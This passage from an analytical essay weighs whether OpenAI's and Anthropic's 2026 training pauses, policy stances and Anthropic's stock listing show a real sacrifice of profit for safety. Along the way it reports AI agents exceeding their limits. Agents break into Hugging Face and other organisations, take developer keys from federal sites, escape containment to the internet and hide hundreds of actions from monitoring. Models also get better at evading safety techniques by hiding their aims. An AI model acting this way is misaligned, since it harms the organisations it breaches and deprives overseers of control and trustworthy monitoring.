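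In the same month, Nolan reports, Anthropic refused the US government's demand to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

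The direct cost was small. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, about 2% of its run-rate revenue at the end of that year. The designation was a much larger threat, because customers who sell to the military might have to drop Claude. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

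Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that its leaders will risk money for a principle, though a selfish company might also have refused if it expected giving in to drive away researchers and customers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in the months after the dispute began, so the refusal didn't visibly damage the business. But Anthropic couldn't have known that in February, and most companies would not start a dispute with the government over a contract worth 2% of their sales.

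However, the principle was about who may use AI and for what, which is closer to a concern about control than to fear of an accident. The refusal didn't delay any model. In one month, Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk to limit how people use its models and dropped a promise that could have slowed their development.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The best-documented training pauses began after AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) attacked real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

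The table relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own announcements for the pauses, and on a Reuters report, citing The Wall Street Journal, for GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments |
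| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | No end date reported |

OpenAI's September training pause was the most sweeping. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites over the summer. One group had found keys meant for software developers at the Department of Education, and another had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being told to. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed.

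The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started about 20 September, when the research model got out, five days before the announcement of the pause. OpenAI didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October, so for three weeks legislators and customers could easily have believed that the pause was still in force.

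OpenAI may have stayed silent for so long to protect users of Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The same announcement disclosed a flaw in Brotli, and companies normally keep such flaws secret until users can install a fix. But OpenAI could have said that it was training again without mentioning Brotli.

OpenAI used the 11 days to test its security by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they had found and blocked internet access before it restarted training. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their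 actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

This was mostly work on containment. Eleven days is enough time to repair containment, but probably far too little to find out why the models kept trying to get past it, or to train them not to.

### Would a selfish company have paused?

A rough calculation suggests that the September pause was cheap for OpenAI. The company had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If half of that was for research and all the research compute had stood idle for 11 days, OpenAI would have wasted about $750 million, less than 0.1% of the $852 billion valuation reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The true waste was smaller, because some of the chips ran the tests. Falling behind competitors could have cost more. Under Gan's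 illustrative numbers, an 11-day delay would cost a lab about 1% of its value, or $8.5 billion for OpenAI, but those numbers are for an all-out race just before superintelligence.

Another serious incident could have cost at least as much. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or stop buying from it. By the end of September, Reuters had confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, and a senator had opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Insurance may not help much, since Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

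Trust matters more to OpenAI now than when individuals provided most of its revenue. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reports that businesses now provide most of its sales, up from 30% previously. A bank considering letting an AI agent into its systems will want to know whether the supplier's agents stay where they are supposed to.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a listing, and OpenAI submitted its own the same month, so both companies had planned their listings before the July attack. A coming listing gives a company a strong reason to avoid scandals, which could favour a pause. It also gives the company a reason to keep its models competitive, which could favour a quick restart, and a pause of 11 days is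 consistent with both motives.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70% during the quarter of the pauses. Brockman credited a doubling of its sales to businesses, which he said came from investments over a longer period. Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly. Pausing training doesn't stop a lab from selling the models it has already released, so neither company had to give up current income to pause. Any commercial damage from the pauses would appear later, as weaker models or delayed releases.

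So OpenAI would have had good reason to pause in September even if its leaders didn't fear a catastrophe. Meta's behaviour supports this reading. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta wasn't founded to prevent a catastrophe, so a similar delay at another lab is weak evidence that the lab was founded for that purpose.

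Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate for a real sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over its own test results, with no reported attack by the model. But customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits of its task, and a new incident in October would have come at a very bad time. Holding back a model that customers wanted and that seemed safe enough to sell would be stronger evidence of concern about safety.

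Some of OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain by commercial motives alone. It gave METR and Redwood Research enough access to find and publish embarrassing weaknesses, and it told the public to expect more pauses, which no company seeking investors would do lightly. OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway, but a company interested only in its reputation would probably have revealed less.

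### Asking for limits on everyone

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for much more than they have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Even one year would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's September pause. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

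Of these measures, hosting evaluators requires a lab to give up the least, because it can keep training at full speed while they work, though they may find problems that lead to a pause. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down alone and thinks the rest of the plan works only if the whole industry takes part.

A founder who sincerely fears catastrophe may call for a binding rule in the belief that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse, and game theory gives that belief some support. But a lab gives up nothing by calling for a rule until somebody enacts it, and the American government had no plans to. Trump said in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". The Los Angeles Times has been sceptical of the industry's other proposals, describing the regulation that the big AI companies want as tantamount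 to self-regulation.

The White House accord that followed on 29 September didn't change this. Trump and the leaders of six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on training. A selfish company could sign it without changing its plans for the next model. (Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the others, signed as well.)

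Amodei's beliefs make his position harder to defend than Altman's. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Anyone who believes that should be willing to give up an enormous amount for even a small reduction in the risk. His answer has to be that Anthropic can't reduce the risk much by acting alone. That may be true, but he has a large financial interest in believing it.

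On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he seemed to go further. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times, he wrote that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He didn't make this conditional on what rivals do. Taken literally, this revives the promise that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. But he didn't say what would count as confidence, who would decide, or what would trigger a pause, so it would be hard for anyone outside the company to show that he had broken his word.

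Where the message and the prospectus conflict, the prospectus deserves more weight because investors can sue over misleading claims in it. A public message on a day of celebration carries much less legal risk.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is also the fullest statement any frontier lab has given investors about safety and profit. OpenAI's listing documents are still confidential, and Brockman has indicated that the company may go public in 2027.

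Anthropic tells investors on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety. It doesn't require them to do so in any particular case, and Delaware law gives the general public no right to sue if they choose profit.

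The filing's risk section is unusually frank. Nolan notes that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also concedes new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down, but Anthropic can't later claim that it didn't foresee the problem.

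Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a duty to the public. Even if some did, demand from others was strong enough that the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Buyers may have trusted Anthropic to handle the risks, or they may have doubted that it would ever give up much profit for safety.

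The listing also gives Anthropic's staff a chance to turn shares into cash, which OpenAI's staff were waiting for in November 2023. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders must wait up to a year. Employees and founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so if its directors ever tried to stop a profitable model for safety reasons, some of the people able to block them would have a lot of money at stake.

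Anthropic could afford a long pause if it wanted one. It raised about $79.4 billion in the offering, not counting shares sold by existing holders, and another $26 billion privately from partners. Together with the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, that comes to about $237 billion. Even before counting any revenue, that is more than three times the $69.8 billion it owes over the next 12 months under its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute. Amodei therefore had some grounds for saying that the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

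Anthropic would have more trouble paying its later bills. The Tech Portal puts its total commitments at about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A pause of a few weeks, or even the year that Amodei asked for, needn't bankrupt the company. But Anthropic can pay for all the compute it has promised to buy only if its sales grow several times larger, which would be much less likely if other labs kept improving their models during a long pause.
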